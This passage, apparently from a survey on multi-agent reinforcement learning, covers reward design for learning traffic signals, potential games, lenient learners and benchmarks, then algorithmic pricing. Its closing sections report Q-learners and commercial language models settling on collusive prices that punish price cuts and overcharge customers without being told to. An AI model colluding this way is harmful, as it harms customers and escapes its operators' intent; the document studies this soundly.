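Pressure is an imperfect measure of congestion, however. If every road into and out of a junction is equally jammed, the differences are zero and the junction receives the best possible reward. The jam would lower the reward only at junctions where cars leave onto emptier roads. Wei, Chen and colleagues argue that their reward maximises the network's throughput, but they rely on Varaiya's result for the fixed rule and do not show that a policy trained on the reward chooses the same phases as that rule.

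A more direct approach adds the neighbours' queues to the reward. *Independent Reinforcement Learning for Weakly Cooperative Multiagent Traffic Control Problem* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2021) averages the number of waiting cars over a junction and its immediate neighbours, and compares this reward with two that cover the whole network. The travel times below are for ordinary independent learners on two simulated city networks and an artificial grid.

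| Whose queues count | Jinan (12 junctions) | Hangzhou (16) | Artificial grid (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The junction's own and its neighbours' | 332 s | 266 s | 361 s |
| All, with nearer junctions weighted more | 349 s | 286 s | 442 s |
| All, weighted equally | 639 s | 315 s | 749 s |

The reward closest to the city's actual goal produced the worst traffic, probably because it was so noisy that each signal could barely detect the effect of its own actions. If one signal in the 12-junction Jinan network shortens its own queue by 6 cars, the average queue falls by only half a car, and the other eleven signals change that average at the same time. The rewards ranked in the same order with a learning method designed to help independent learners cooperate, although the gaps were smaller.

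These agents used a discount factor of 0.9 per ten-second decision, or about 0.53 over a one-minute cycle. That is well below 0.76, the point at which A starts to prefer always sending 6 to always sending 10. Agents that discount this steeply have little reason to prevent spillback for their own benefit, so most of the incentive has to come from including the neighbours' queues in the reward. But Zhang, Jin and colleagues did not test a reward based only on a junction's own queues, so their results do not show how much including the neighbours' queues helped.

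Goel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SocialLight*, did make that comparison. They also tried to remove the noise by estimating how much each signal contributes to its neighbourhood's reward. During training, a critic estimates the neighbourhood's return Q from the observations o and actions of the signal and its neighbours. The basic form of the contribution is

Q(o, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ π(a | o) Q(o, a, a₋ᵢ),

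where aᵢ is the signal's own action, a₋ᵢ stands for its neighbours' actions, and the sum runs over every action a that the signal could have taken. Suppose the neighbourhood's return is −40 if the signal switches and −50 if it keeps its phase, and its policy chooses each half the time. The average is −45, so switching contributes +5. If a neighbour's poor choice lowers both returns by 20, the contribution of switching is still +5. The researchers found training on this basic form unstable, so their final method also uses the rewards observed over the following steps.

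On a simulated grid of 25 junctions, they compared three versions of the same learning algorithm, each with a single policy for all junctions.

| What the agents learned from | Average queue | Average trip time |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reward | 1.71 cars | 395 s |
| The sum of their own and their neighbours' rewards | 1.11 cars | 386 s |
| Their estimated contribution to that sum | 0.74 cars | 310 s |

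Adding the neighbours' rewards shortened queues by a third but cut trip times by only 2 percent. Estimating each agent's contribution to the same reward cut trip times by a further 20 percent. The agents needed a clearer signal of how their actions affected the reward more than they needed a different goal.

The benefit also depended on the network. On one of two traffic datasets for a New York network of 196 junctions, average travel time was 761 seconds with *SocialLight* and 979 with the best earlier method. On one of the Hangzhou datasets, it was 256 seconds with *SocialLight* and 262 with the fixed max-pressure rule. *SocialLight* also requires junctions to communicate even after training, since each signal receives its neighbours' observations.

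### When signals form a potential game

Game theory has a precise condition under which agents that pursue their own rewards also improve a common measure. A game is a *potential game* if a single function Φ of everyone's choices satisfies

uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every change from aᵢ to aᵢ′ that it could make alone. Here uᵢ is the agent's reward. Any change that benefits one agent raises Φ by the same amount. If the number of options is finite and agents take turns to improve their own rewards, they must eventually stop, because Φ cannot keep rising. They stop at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no agent can gain by changing its choice alone.

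Signals form a potential game if they all receive the network's total reward, which then serves as Φ. Cheng, Epelman and Smith used repeated rounds of such a game, with each signal as a player, to search for timing plans for 75 signals in Troy, Michigan. In simulations of normal traffic, the resulting plans cut average travel time by more than 20 percent compared with a fixed timetable.

Rewarding each signal with the sum of its own junction's reward and its neighbours' rewards also gives a potential game if no signal's choice affects traffic beyond its neighbours. When one signal changes its choice, that sum then changes by exactly as much as the network's total reward. But platoons and queues can travel further than one junction, so on a real network the two changes are only approximately equal.

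Rewards based only on a junction's own queues can also form a potential game, but the network benefits only if the potential function Φ measures how well the whole network is doing. In the example, B always clears as many cars as it can, so only A has a choice, and A's own reward meets the definition of Φ. When A fills the road, this Φ improves by 5 cars while the network's queues grow by 15.

Even a suitable potential function Φ does not guarantee the best outcome. Bazzan's game between neighbouring signals is a potential game, but settling on the worse direction is one of its Nash equilibria, and her signals sometimes did so.

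A signal's choices also affect later queues. *Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a *Markov potential game* as one in which Φ tracks the agents' cumulative rewards. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues prove in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) that independent learners using a standard gradient method converge to a Nash equilibrium in such games. They also show that a game can be a potential game in every state without being a Markov potential game. So signals whose interests match at every moment, with the current queues taken as fixed, may still conflict over the queues they create for later.

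### Can separate rewards be enough?

Hashimoto, Fukuda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network-wide Optimum Signal Control by Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning utilizing Traffic Wave Propagation* that signals can reach the network's optimum even if each signal's reward leaves out the effects on other junctions. The network's reward is the negative of the total growth in queues. They assign each road to the junction at its downstream end, which splits this reward into one part per junction. A change of lights affects other junctions only after a delay, because cars need time to drive forward and congestion needs time to spread backward. If each decision lasts less than this delay, a junction's reward during that decision depends only on its own action. The researchers conclude that the whole network does best when each junction maximises its own long-run return.

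The conclusion does not follow, because the delay only postpones the effect on other junctions. The road from A to B holds 20 cars, so it is about 150 metres long and takes 11 seconds to drive at 50 km/h. If the signals make a decision every five seconds, this road meets the condition. A still gains by filling the road, which leaves B with 20 more cars. The proof works backward from the last decision, and it fails once the period it covers is long enough for one junction's action to affect another.

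The simulation results were better than this objection suggests. Five junctions on a one-way main road each had slightly more traffic than they could serve. At the study's flow rates, a junction leaves 96 side-street cars per hour unserved if it gives priority to the main road, and 120 main-road cars unserved if it gives priority to the side street. A junction that counts only its own queues should therefore favour the main road. If all five did so, 480 cars per hour would go unserved across the network. If all five favoured the side streets, only 120 would, because the first junction would hold back the excess main-road traffic for all of them.

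The trained signals reached nearly the best plan for the network, with green times averaging 64 seconds for the main road and 74 seconds for the side streets. This is evidence that separate learners can find such a plan, at least on a one-way road with constant demand and no turning. The proof fails over longer periods, so it is unclear why the first junction learned to allow the longer queue.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Dependency Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, make a related claim: if spillback never occurs, independent learning achieves the same result as central learning. Their proof assumes that

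P(s₁′, s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) = P(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × P(s₂′ | s₂, a₂),

so that what happens next at each junction depends only on its own state and action. The network's value is then the sum of two unrelated values, and maximising each one maximises the sum. This reasoning is correct for two junctions with no traffic between them. When a road connects them, the cars that the first releases arrive at the second whether or not there is spillback, and green waves form because of exactly this link.

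Suppose A can serve its main road either at the start of each cycle or 20 seconds later, with the same effect on its own queues. Because of side-street traffic at B, the main-road green there can suit only the earlier platoon. A central controller would choose the earlier time, but A's training doesn't favor it because A's reward is the same either way.

The claim can still be roughly true where platoons have spread out before they arrive, or where the second junction can easily adjust to them. For instance, Song and colleagues' decentralised signals nearly matched central control.

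Zhang, Wang and colleagues simulated two junctions 300 metres apart at several rates of spillback. They compared three other methods with their own, which updates the two junctions' parameters separately or jointly depending on whether spillback occurs. None of the three was an ordinary central learner, so the experiment did not test whether independent learners can match one when there is no spillback. Their method did best at every rate, including zero, where the theory predicts that independent learners should eventually do equally well. Other differences between the algorithms could explain the gap.

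Spillback also has an effect that the claim leaves out. When the road to B fills up, A's own cars can no longer move, so A's reward reflects some of the delay. Without spillback, A's reward never reflects the queue it has sent to B, so the condition that is supposed to make independent learning sufficient also removes the only incentive A's own reward gives it to send fewer cars.

### How much of the cooperation comes from the designer

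Traffic signals can learn to coordinate their green lights even when each signal's reward counts only its own queues. A grid experiment by Goel and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much such rewards can achieve. Trips averaged 885 seconds under a simple rule that always served the longest queue, 395 seconds with learners that had their own rewards, and 310 seconds with the full *SocialLight* method. About 85 percent of the total improvement was therefore achieved without including neighbours in the reward. However, the simple rule is easy to beat, and the share would probably be smaller on short, crowded roads where one junction's queue often blocks another.

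Holding cars back to help another junction is cooperation in the stricter sense. Designers usually encourage it by including neighbours' traffic in each signal's reward, though the five-junction simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues may be an exception. Pressure rewards count the cars on the next road, and neighbourhood rewards count the queues at the next junctions. The signals still have to learn which actions help.

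A city can make that decision because it sets the rewards of all its signals. When companies train AI agents separately, each company chooses its own agent's reward and has little reason to penalize that agent for harming a competitor. The traffic studies do not test that situation, but their results suggest that such agents could learn to coordinate their timing without learning to hold back for one another.

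## Learning at the same time as the neighbours

During training, a signal's reward depends on neighbours that keep changing how they act. An independent learner has no separate record of those changes. In the simplest case, where agents face the same choice again and again, its Q-learning update shortens to

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ],

where a is the agent's own action. The neighbours' actions do not appear in the formula, so Q(a) averages over whatever they were doing when the agent chose a. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, compare such agents with *joint-action learners*, which also observe what the others did.

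Learning together can help agents coordinate. In one of Claus and Boutilier's games, two agents each choose between two actions and receive 10 if they match and nothing if they differ. While both choose at random, each action yields 5 on average, so neither looks better. Once the agents start to favour the action with the higher estimate, small chance differences grow. If one agent happens to choose the first action more often, that action yields more for the other agent, which then chooses it more often too. In 100 trials, the independent learners coordinated quickly, settling on each of the two matching pairs about half the time. The joint-action learners did only somewhat better.

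### How old experience misleads

With α = 0.1, a result keeps less than a tenth of its original weight after 22 further updates of the same entry. A learner with a table therefore soon forgets a neighbour's old behaviour, at least for actions that it still tries. Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, usually stores past decisions in a *replay memory* and trains on random samples from it. This reduces the amount of new data needed when the surroundings are stationary, because old experience stays valid. The signals that Zhang, Jin and colleagues trained on networks in Jinan and Hangzhou each had a memory of 200,000 decisions. At 360 decisions per simulated hour, that memory covers more than 550 hours of traffic, during which every neighbour's policy may have changed many times.

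Suppose a signal at junction B can turn green early or late. Turning green early used to leave 4 cars waiting, but it leaves 12 now that the neighbouring signal at A has learned to hold its green for longer. Turning green late leaves 8 either way. If four-fifths of B's memory dates from before A's change, B's estimate for the early green is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 waiting cars. This is below 8, so B keeps turning green early, although that is now the worse choice, and A learns partly from the longer queues that result.

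Random exploration by one signal also makes it harder for its neighbours to learn. If each of 16 signals picks a random action 5 percent of the time, at least one of them does so in 56 percent of decision steps (1 − 0.95¹⁶). A signal may then get a poor result from a good choice because a neighbour was experimenting. Ding and Pournaras describe a related difficulty on a congested road, where a junction cannot easily determine whether its queue comes from its own timing, from too many cars released upstream or from too little room downstream. It may then reinforce a bad action or overreact to congestion that a neighbour caused.

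### The climbing game

Agents can also settle on a poor joint choice even when their experience is fresh and the rewards are deterministic. The standard example is Claus and Boutilier's *climbing game*, in which one agent picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell as their reward.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
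| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, and the agents have no conflict of interest. But while the column agent plays at random, the row agent's average payoff is (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 for row 1, −5.7 for row 2 and 1.7 for row 3. While the row agent plays at random, the column agent's averages for its three actions are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore begin to prefer their third action, and they end up with a payoff of 5.

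From there, they can improve one step at a time. With the column agent at column 3, the row agent does better by moving to row 2, which pays 6. The column agent's best reply to row 2 is column 2, which pays 7. Neither can then gain by moving alone, since a switch to row 1 or column 1 would lower the payoff by 37 points. They would have to switch to row 1 and column 1 together, and independent learners have no way to arrange this. A little exploration isn't enough either. If the column agent chooses only between columns 1 and 2, row 1 becomes the row agent's best choice only when the column agent already picks column 1 more than 73 percent of the time.

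Suppose two junctions close together can each choose from several timings. One is a tightly matched timing that works very well if both junctions use it but blocks the road if only one does. Another is a cautious timetable that never does much harm. While each junction is still experimenting, the cautious timetable looks best.

In a related game, two joint choices earn a reward of 10, a safe one earns 2, and the agents are penalised if each aims for a different one of the two best choices. If they choose at random, the safe action has the higher average reward once the penalty exceeds 8. Claus and Boutilier found that with a penalty of 100, the agents were virtually certain to settle on the safe choice, and that smaller penalties made the best outcomes more likely. They plotted this for joint-action learners, which see their partner's actions, and report the same general pattern for independent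 learners. Seeing the partner's actions therefore does not remove the problem, because the agent still judges its own actions by how the partner has behaved so far.

In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) call this preference for actions that do tolerably well with any partner *relative overgeneralization*. It can occur only when each agent has at least three actions. A signal that can only keep or switch its phase has two actions at each decision, but it has four possible plans over two consecutive decisions.

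### Leniency and forgetting

One remedy is to judge an action by its best result instead of its average. In the climbing game, the row agent's estimates would then be 11, 7 and 5, and both agents would choose their first action. Wei and Luke point out that this fails when rewards are partly random, because the highest reward may be due to luck. At a junction, for example, a queue can be short only because few cars arrived. *Lenient* learners therefore give little weight to bad results early in training, when partners still act almost at random, and gradually shift to the ordinary average.

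Zhang, Jin and colleagues combine leniency with forgetting in a signal controller called CIL-DDQN. Each junction trains its own network on the difference δ between what an experience suggests an action is worth and what the network currently predicts. Before training, the program changes δ to

- e δ if the result was better than predicted,
- (1 − l) e δ if it was worse.

The importance e starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.5 percent after every simulated hour. The leniency l starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over 800,000 decisions. Training minimises the square of the adjusted difference, so at first a result that is worse than expected has a quarter of the weight of one that is better than expected.

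This starting value is too low for the climbing game. The table shows the row agent's estimates while the column agent plays at random.

| Choice | Ordinary average | Worse-than-predicted results count a quarter | Best result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −6.3 | 2.3 | 11 |
| Row 2 | −5.7 | 2.4 | 7 |
| Row 3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5 |

Row 3 still leads in the middle column. Both agents would prefer their first action only if leniency were above about 0.62. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested their method, CIL-DDQN, on a milder two-step game. In that game, full exploration would lead ordinary independent learners to an inferior equilibrium, but CIL-DDQN found the best one.

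Forgetting does help in the example of the early and late greens. If a fifth of a 555-hour memory dates from after A's change, the shrinking importance gives that fifth about two-thirds of the total weight. B's estimate for the early green rises from 5.6 to 9.4 waiting cars, and B correctly switches to the late one. But leniency can prevent this correction. With l at 0.5, the estimate is only 6.7, and B keeps the outdated choice. Leniency discounts lasting changes for the worse as well as a neighbour's passing mistakes, which is one reason to reduce it over time.

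The traffic results were good where junctions affected each other strongly. The table shows average travel times in seconds.

| Method | Jinan (12 junctions) | Hangzhou (16) | Artificial grid (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIL-DDQN | 255 | 264 | 250 |
| Ordinary independent learners | 332 | 266 | 361 |
| An older lenient method | 569 | 515 | 712 |
| CoLight, with communication between junctions | 294 | 284 | 563 |

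CIL-DDQN cut travel time by 23 percent in Jinan and 31 percent on the grid, but by only 1 percent in Hangzhou, where traffic was light enough for the junctions to work almost separately. The older lenient method, which tracks leniency for each situation and action, failed to converge. Changing the two decay rates made little difference in Jinan, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues report no results for either mechanism alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from leniency and how much from forgetting.

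The rewards for the signals in the first three rows also included their neighbours' queues. Each signal had its own network and learned from its own experience, but the designers had given them partly shared goals.

Leniency also relies on partners improving in a compatible way. Wei and Luke cite earlier experiments in which lenient learners easily found the best equilibrium with copies of themselves but struggled with partners that used entirely different algorithms.

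### What theory guarantees

Leonardos and colleagues proved that independent learners in Markov potential games converge to a Nash equilibrium, but it may not be the best one. The climbing game is a Markov potential game because both agents receive the same payoff. It has equilibria with payoffs of 7 and 11, and convergence to either is consistent with the theorem.

The theorem assumes that every agent observes the full state, but a traffic signal observes only nearby roads. Signals with purely local rewards also may not form a potential game.

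Another line of theory relies on influence fading with distance. Suppose a junction can affect only itself and its immediate neighbours within one decision step. An action k junctions away then cannot affect a signal's reward until k steps later, so it can change the signal's return by at most

γᵏ R / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward per step. With γ = 0.9, the limit for an action five junctions away is 59 percent of its value at distance zero. Real traffic moves more slowly. At 36 seconds per 500-metre road, an effect that travels with the cars needs about 18 ten-second decisions to pass five junctions. The limit is then 15 percent, and the actual influence is smaller still, because platoons spread out and cars turn off.

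In 2020, Guannan Qu, Adam Wierman and Na Li used this property to prove that agents can learn from information within κ steps of themselves and still come close to a stationary point of the network's total return, which is a set of policies that no small adjustment would improve. The error shrinks geometrically as κ grows. A stationary point can still be far from the best set of policies. In 2022, Qu and other colleagues proved that agents using a related algorithm come close to the best policy, with a gap that also shrinks as κ grows. Both results support local information as a basis for good control when the agents pursue the average reward of the whole network. They do not cover agents that each pursue their own reward.

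### Independent learners in the RESCO benchmark

How much independence costs in practice is harder to say, because traffic papers long tested their methods on different road networks. Ault and Sharon (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, built a common test called RESCO from two established traffic simulations of the German cities of Cologne and Ingolstadt. They compared four learning methods:

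- IDQN gives each signal its own Q-learning network and a reward based on waiting time at its own junction.
- IPPO is also independent but adjusts its policy directly, with proximal policy optimisation.
- MPLight uses one policy for all signals and rewards them with pressure, which includes the queues on the roads ahead.
- FMA2C includes neighbours in each signal's reward and adds regional managers that set goals for the signals.

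The table shows average trip times in seconds on the four tasks with several junctions.

| Method | Ingolstadt corridor | Ingolstadt region | Cologne corridor | Cologne region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDQN | 69 | 197 | 59 | 86 |
| IPPO | 68 | 205 | 57 | 86 |
| MPLight | 77 | 216 | 102 | 124 |
| FMA2C | 85 | 227 | 62 | 98 |

The independent methods were faster on every task. However, these figures come from each method's best training episode, so they leave out a lot of instability. In the Ingolstadt region, MPLight's average delay was 78 seconds at its best and later rose above 200. IPPO failed to converge on two of the four tasks. Over the last ten episodes, IDQN was the best method everywhere except the Cologne region.

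On artificial grids, the coordinated methods had done much better. On a 16-junction grid, FMA2C improved on IDQN by 44 percent, more than twice the 19 percent its developers had reported. Ault and Sharon conclude that such grids are a poor guide to realistic networks. They suspect that MPLight's single policy could not serve junctions with very different layouts.

The methods also gave their signals different information. IDQN received queue lengths, approaching cars, speeds and waiting times, while the coordinated methods kept the observations from their original designs. Giving MPLight the extra measurements helped on only one task, so better information probably does not explain the whole gap. But the benchmark compared complete designs and did not isolate the effect of coordination.

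*Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Applied to Multi-intersection Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2022) then tested nine general-purpose algorithms, three independent and six with central training. In the Ingolstadt region, only independent methods converged. In the smaller Cologne region, one centrally trained method roughly matched IDQN. Two others failed on every task, probably because their settings were unsuitable for traffic. Coordination was hardest in the Cologne corridor, where junctions are close together, and no algorithm of either kind beat a fixed timetable there. Independent learners thus won many of these comparisons but did not learn to coordinate well in the corridor, where coordination mattered most.

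### Newer comparisons

More recent coordinated methods perform much better, but many of their tests do not compare them with fully independent learners. In *CoordLight*, each signal observes its neighbours as well as its own roads. During training, its critic also receives the neighbours' actions and learns which neighbours matter most at each moment. The reward counts the queues on outgoing roads, and all the junctions run the same policy.

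*CoordLight* had shorter travel times than the earlier *SocialLight* method on all seven datasets from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, by between 2.5 and 13 percent. On the busier New York dataset, with 196 junctions, its average was 1,039 seconds, against 1,107 for *SocialLight* and 1,536 for the max-pressure rule. But *SocialLight* also shares one policy and uses neighbourhood rewards, so these results compare two forms of coordination. The researchers also tested a simpler version trained by IPPO. The full design was better on every measure, but they published training curves for this test without final travel times. Even the IPPO version is not fully independent, because all signals in a network run the same policy in their experiments.

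*A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaali, Yazdani and Abdoos, 2025) includes a baseline that does fit the strict definition. Each of 21 signals on a simulated grid has its own neural network, observes only its own junction and receives a reward for its own queues. In the coordinated versions, the signals in a region share a policy, and their observations and rewards cover either their immediate neighbours or the whole region. Another version shares the policy but keeps observations and rewards local. The table shows average waiting times in seconds over ten test runs.

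| What the signals had | Light traffic | Heavy traffic | Heaviest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 36 | 67 | 400 |
| Shared policy, own observations and rewards | 32 | 73 | 94 |
| Shared policy, neighbours included | 28 | 68 | 95 |
| Shared policy, whole region included | 38 | 65 | 76 |
| No learning: greens extended while cars keep arriving | 34 | 76 | 91 |

In light traffic, waits were 26 percent longer with independent learners than with the best coordinated version, but in heavy traffic they were only 2 percent longer. With 10 percent more cars, the independent signals broke down while all the others kept working. Their waiting times in the heaviest traffic had a standard deviation of 214 seconds between runs, so probably only some runs ended in gridlock. Nobody could have predicted this from an average taken in ordinary conditions.

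The policies were fixed during the tests, so the breakdown did not come from neighbours that were still learning. All the signals had trained on a steady flow of cars, but the test traffic had peaks. Each independent network had learned only from its own junction, while a shared network had learned from every junction in its region. Sharing a policy was enough to prevent the breakdown, although in merely heavy traffic it lengthened waits unless the signals also had regional information.

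Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, better isolate the effect of central training. They simulated five closely spaced junctions on a road in Taoyuan, Taiwan, and trained the signals with either IPPO, where each critic uses local information, or MAPPO, where a central critic uses the state of the whole network. The signals observed their neighbours in both cases, and only the critic differed. At the peak hour, travel time averaged 298 seconds with IPPO and 231 with MAPPO, a reduction of 23 percent. Off-peak, the averages were 134 and 124 seconds. Travel times were longer with IPPO than with the max-pressure rule at both times of day.

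These figures are single averages, with no measure of how much they vary between training runs. They also contrast with the three-junction simulations by Song and colleagues, where decentralised signals were only slightly slower than a central controller. The Taoyuan road has turning traffic, short gaps between lights and more junctions, so each signal's choices affect its neighbours more.

Huang and colleagues also trained signals that observed only their own junction but learned with the central critic. Their peak travel time was 243 seconds, compared with 298 seconds for the IPPO signals, even though the IPPO signals could observe their neighbours. On this road, the advantage of coordination came mainly from information used in training. AI agents from competing companies would normally lack that advantage, since no common critic would have scored their choices.

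## How pricing algorithms come to collude

Coordination among traffic signals that learn side by side can help most drivers, but pricing programs that learn the same way can end up raising each other's profits at their customers' expense. Economists can measure this precisely, because in a simple market they can calculate what two sellers would charge if they competed and if they acted as one firm.

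### A market with two sellers

Much of this research uses one model, in which two sellers set their prices at the same moment, again and again. Seller 1's share of the customers is

Q₁ = exp(μ(a − p₁)) / [ exp(μ(a − p₁)) + exp(μ(a − p₂)) + exp(μa₀) ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices, a is the quality of the products, a₀ is the value of buying neither (the *outside option*), and μ sets how strongly customers react to price. Economists call this *logit demand*. A seller that charges slightly less than its rival gets somewhat more customers, but not all of them. Each customer brings a profit of p₁ − c, where c is the cost of one unit.

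The *competitive price* is the Nash equilibrium, at which neither seller can earn more by changing its own price alone. A small price rise brings in more from each customer who stays, but it drives customers away at the rate μQ₁(1 − Q₁). The two effects cancel when

p₁ − c = 1 / [ μ(1 − Q₁) ].

Without an outside option, two equal sellers each get half the customers, and the competitive price is c + 2/μ (Nisan and Zerah, 2026, *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*). With c = 1 and μ = 4, this price is 1.5. The *monopoly price*, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, has no upper limit in this version of the market because customers have to buy at any price.

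If customers can leave without buying (with a = 2 and a₀ = 0), the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The table gives the profits per period calculated from the formula.

| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.66 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66, seller 2 charges 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

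When both sellers charge the monopoly price, either can gain 0.075 by cutting its price to 1.66. If the rival responds by charging the competitive price from then on, the seller that cut its price loses 0.114 in every later period. The cut is profitable overall only if the discount factor γ is below about 0.4. Two sellers that each pursue only their own profit can therefore keep prices high if they react to each other's past prices and give enough weight to the future.

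### Q-learners that punish price cuts

In 2020 it was an open question whether simple learning programs would find such strategies by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learners set prices in this market. Each could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. Each program saw both prices from the previous period, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, one for each combination of those two prices and its next price. The programs began by choosing at random and gradually explored less. They exchanged no messages and had no prior knowledge of the market.

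The researchers measured how much of the possible extra profit the sellers captured:

Δ = (π − π_comp) / (π_mono − π_comp).

Here π is the average profit per seller once the policies have settled, and the other two terms are the profits at the competitive and monopoly prices. Δ was between 70 and 90 percent over a wide range of learning and exploration rates, and 85 percent in the setting the researchers studied most closely. In the table's units, a Δ of 85 percent means each seller earned about 0.32, compared with 0.223 at the competitive price.

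High prices alone do not show how the sellers sustained them, so Calvano and colleagues forced one of the trained programs to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period. From a shared price of 1.78, for example, it went down to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut lost money for the program that made it. After a small forced cut, both prices fell below the level of that cut before recovering. The researchers find this hard to explain unless the programs were punishing the cut.

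With middling settings, the policies took an average of 850,000 periods of learning to settle, or about 19 months if prices changed once a minute. The experiment showed that collusion can emerge without instructions or communication, but Calvano and colleagues left open how fast it could happen in a real market.

### Threats or faulty learning?

High prices can also come from learners that have explored badly. Suppose two sellers without any memory happen to move between 1.92 and 1.66 in step, perhaps because both explore on the same schedule. Each seller estimates what a price earns by averaging over its rival's behaviour, so both estimate 0.337 for the high price and 0.293 for the low one, and both stay high. Yet the low price earns more whatever the rival does: 0.412 against 0.337 if the rival stays high, and 0.293 against 0.201 if it stays low. The sellers keep their prices high because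 each has had too little experience of changing its price while the other's stayed the same, not because of any threat.

Calvano and colleagues discuss a 2008 experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in which Q-learners chose how much to produce. The learners restricted output, which raised prices, and they did so even more when they had no memory and ignored the future. Threats cannot work under those conditions, so the learners had probably failed to find their best strategy.

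Calvano and colleagues repeated both tests in their own market and got the opposite result. Rounding to the 15 available prices can produce a Δ of up to 12 percent, and without memory Δ was only slightly above that level. With memory but a discount factor of 0.35, Δ was 16 percent. It rose a little when the factor fell further, which the researchers attribute to faster updating of the tables. Slower and more thorough exploration also tended to raise profits, up to a point. If poor exploration had caused the high prices, they should have dropped instead. In about half the sessions, each program's policy was an exact best reply to the other's. In the main setting, the programs lost an average of only 0.2 percent by not playing a best reply.

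Threats therefore explain most of the extra profit these Q-learners make. Some other programs charge high prices because of faulty learning instead. Customers pay too much in either case, but better exploration would lower only the prices caused by faulty learning.

### Learners that end at competitive prices

Some other learning methods do not collude in the same market. Nisan and Zerah simulated two standard ones for a million periods, and both settled at the competitive price. Both methods have *no external regret*, which means that in the long run a learner does at least as well as it would have done by always charging the single price that turned out best in hindsight.

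That property is not the reason. In the market without an outside option, with c = 0 and μ = 1, the competitive price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 10 in ten rounds out of eleven and 100 in the remaining round, always at the same time. Each earns an average of 9.1 per round. A seller that always charged about 8 would win most customers in the low-price rounds but earn only about 7.1. A seller that always charged about 95 would win nearly all the customers in the high-price rounds and almost none in the others, and would earn about 8.6. Neither seller has any regret, because no fixed price would have earned it more, yet their customers pay at least five times the competitive price. Nisan and Zerah prove that an arrangement of this kind exists for any target price above the competitive one, and that some no-regret learners will reach it.

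A different condition does rule out collusion. Let rˢ(a) be what action a would have earned in round s, given what the other players did. Nisan and Zerah call a *δ-empirically dominated* up to round t if there is another action a′ such that

|{ s ≤ t : rˢ(a) ≥ rˢ(a′) }| ≤ δt.

That is, a′ would have earned strictly more in all but a small share δ of the rounds. A learner is *domination-avoiding* if it almost never plays such actions in the long run. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that, against any opponent and in any long enough run, the learner plays a δ-dominated action in a randomly chosen round with probability at most ε.

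Their theorem concerns *iterated elimination*, which means deleting every action that another action beats against all the opponents' remaining options, and repeating this until no more actions can be deleted. If every player in a finite game is domination-avoiding, the probability that a player uses a deleted action in a randomly chosen round tends to zero.

In the two-seller market, deletion leads to the competitive price. If c = 1 and μ = 4, again without an outside option, and the highest price allowed is 3, then the best reply to 3 is 2.58. The best reply to any lower price is lower still, so a seller that charges more than 2.58 would always do better at 2.58. Once both sellers have dropped the prices above 2.58, the highest best reply falls to 2.24, then 1.97, then 1.78, and continues towards 1.5. The same process removes low prices, starting with the lowest. If sellers can choose only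 from a list of prices, the prices that remain are within two steps of the competitive price.

The theorem does not apply to the Q-learners because they add the estimated value of the next observation to the profit they have just made. Cutting from 1.92 to 1.66 earns more in the current period against any rival price up to 1.92, so a domination-avoiding seller must eventually make the cut. A Q-learner can learn that the cut leads to a price war and keep its price at 1.92. Many standard methods are domination-avoiding, including some that remember past prices, so memory does not explain the difference.

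Nisan and Zerah say the main limitation of their result is that sufficiently clever agents will not meet the definition and will be able to collude. The theorem also describes only the long run and requires both sellers to be domination-avoiding. Earlier work they cite found collusive prices in cases where only one seller had no regret.

### Sellers run by language models

In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues replaced the two sellers with commercial language models. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models charged collusive prices without instructions to collude or any way to communicate. The runs lasted 300 rounds, a tiny fraction of what the Q-learners had needed. A language model already has general knowledge about markets when it sets its first price.

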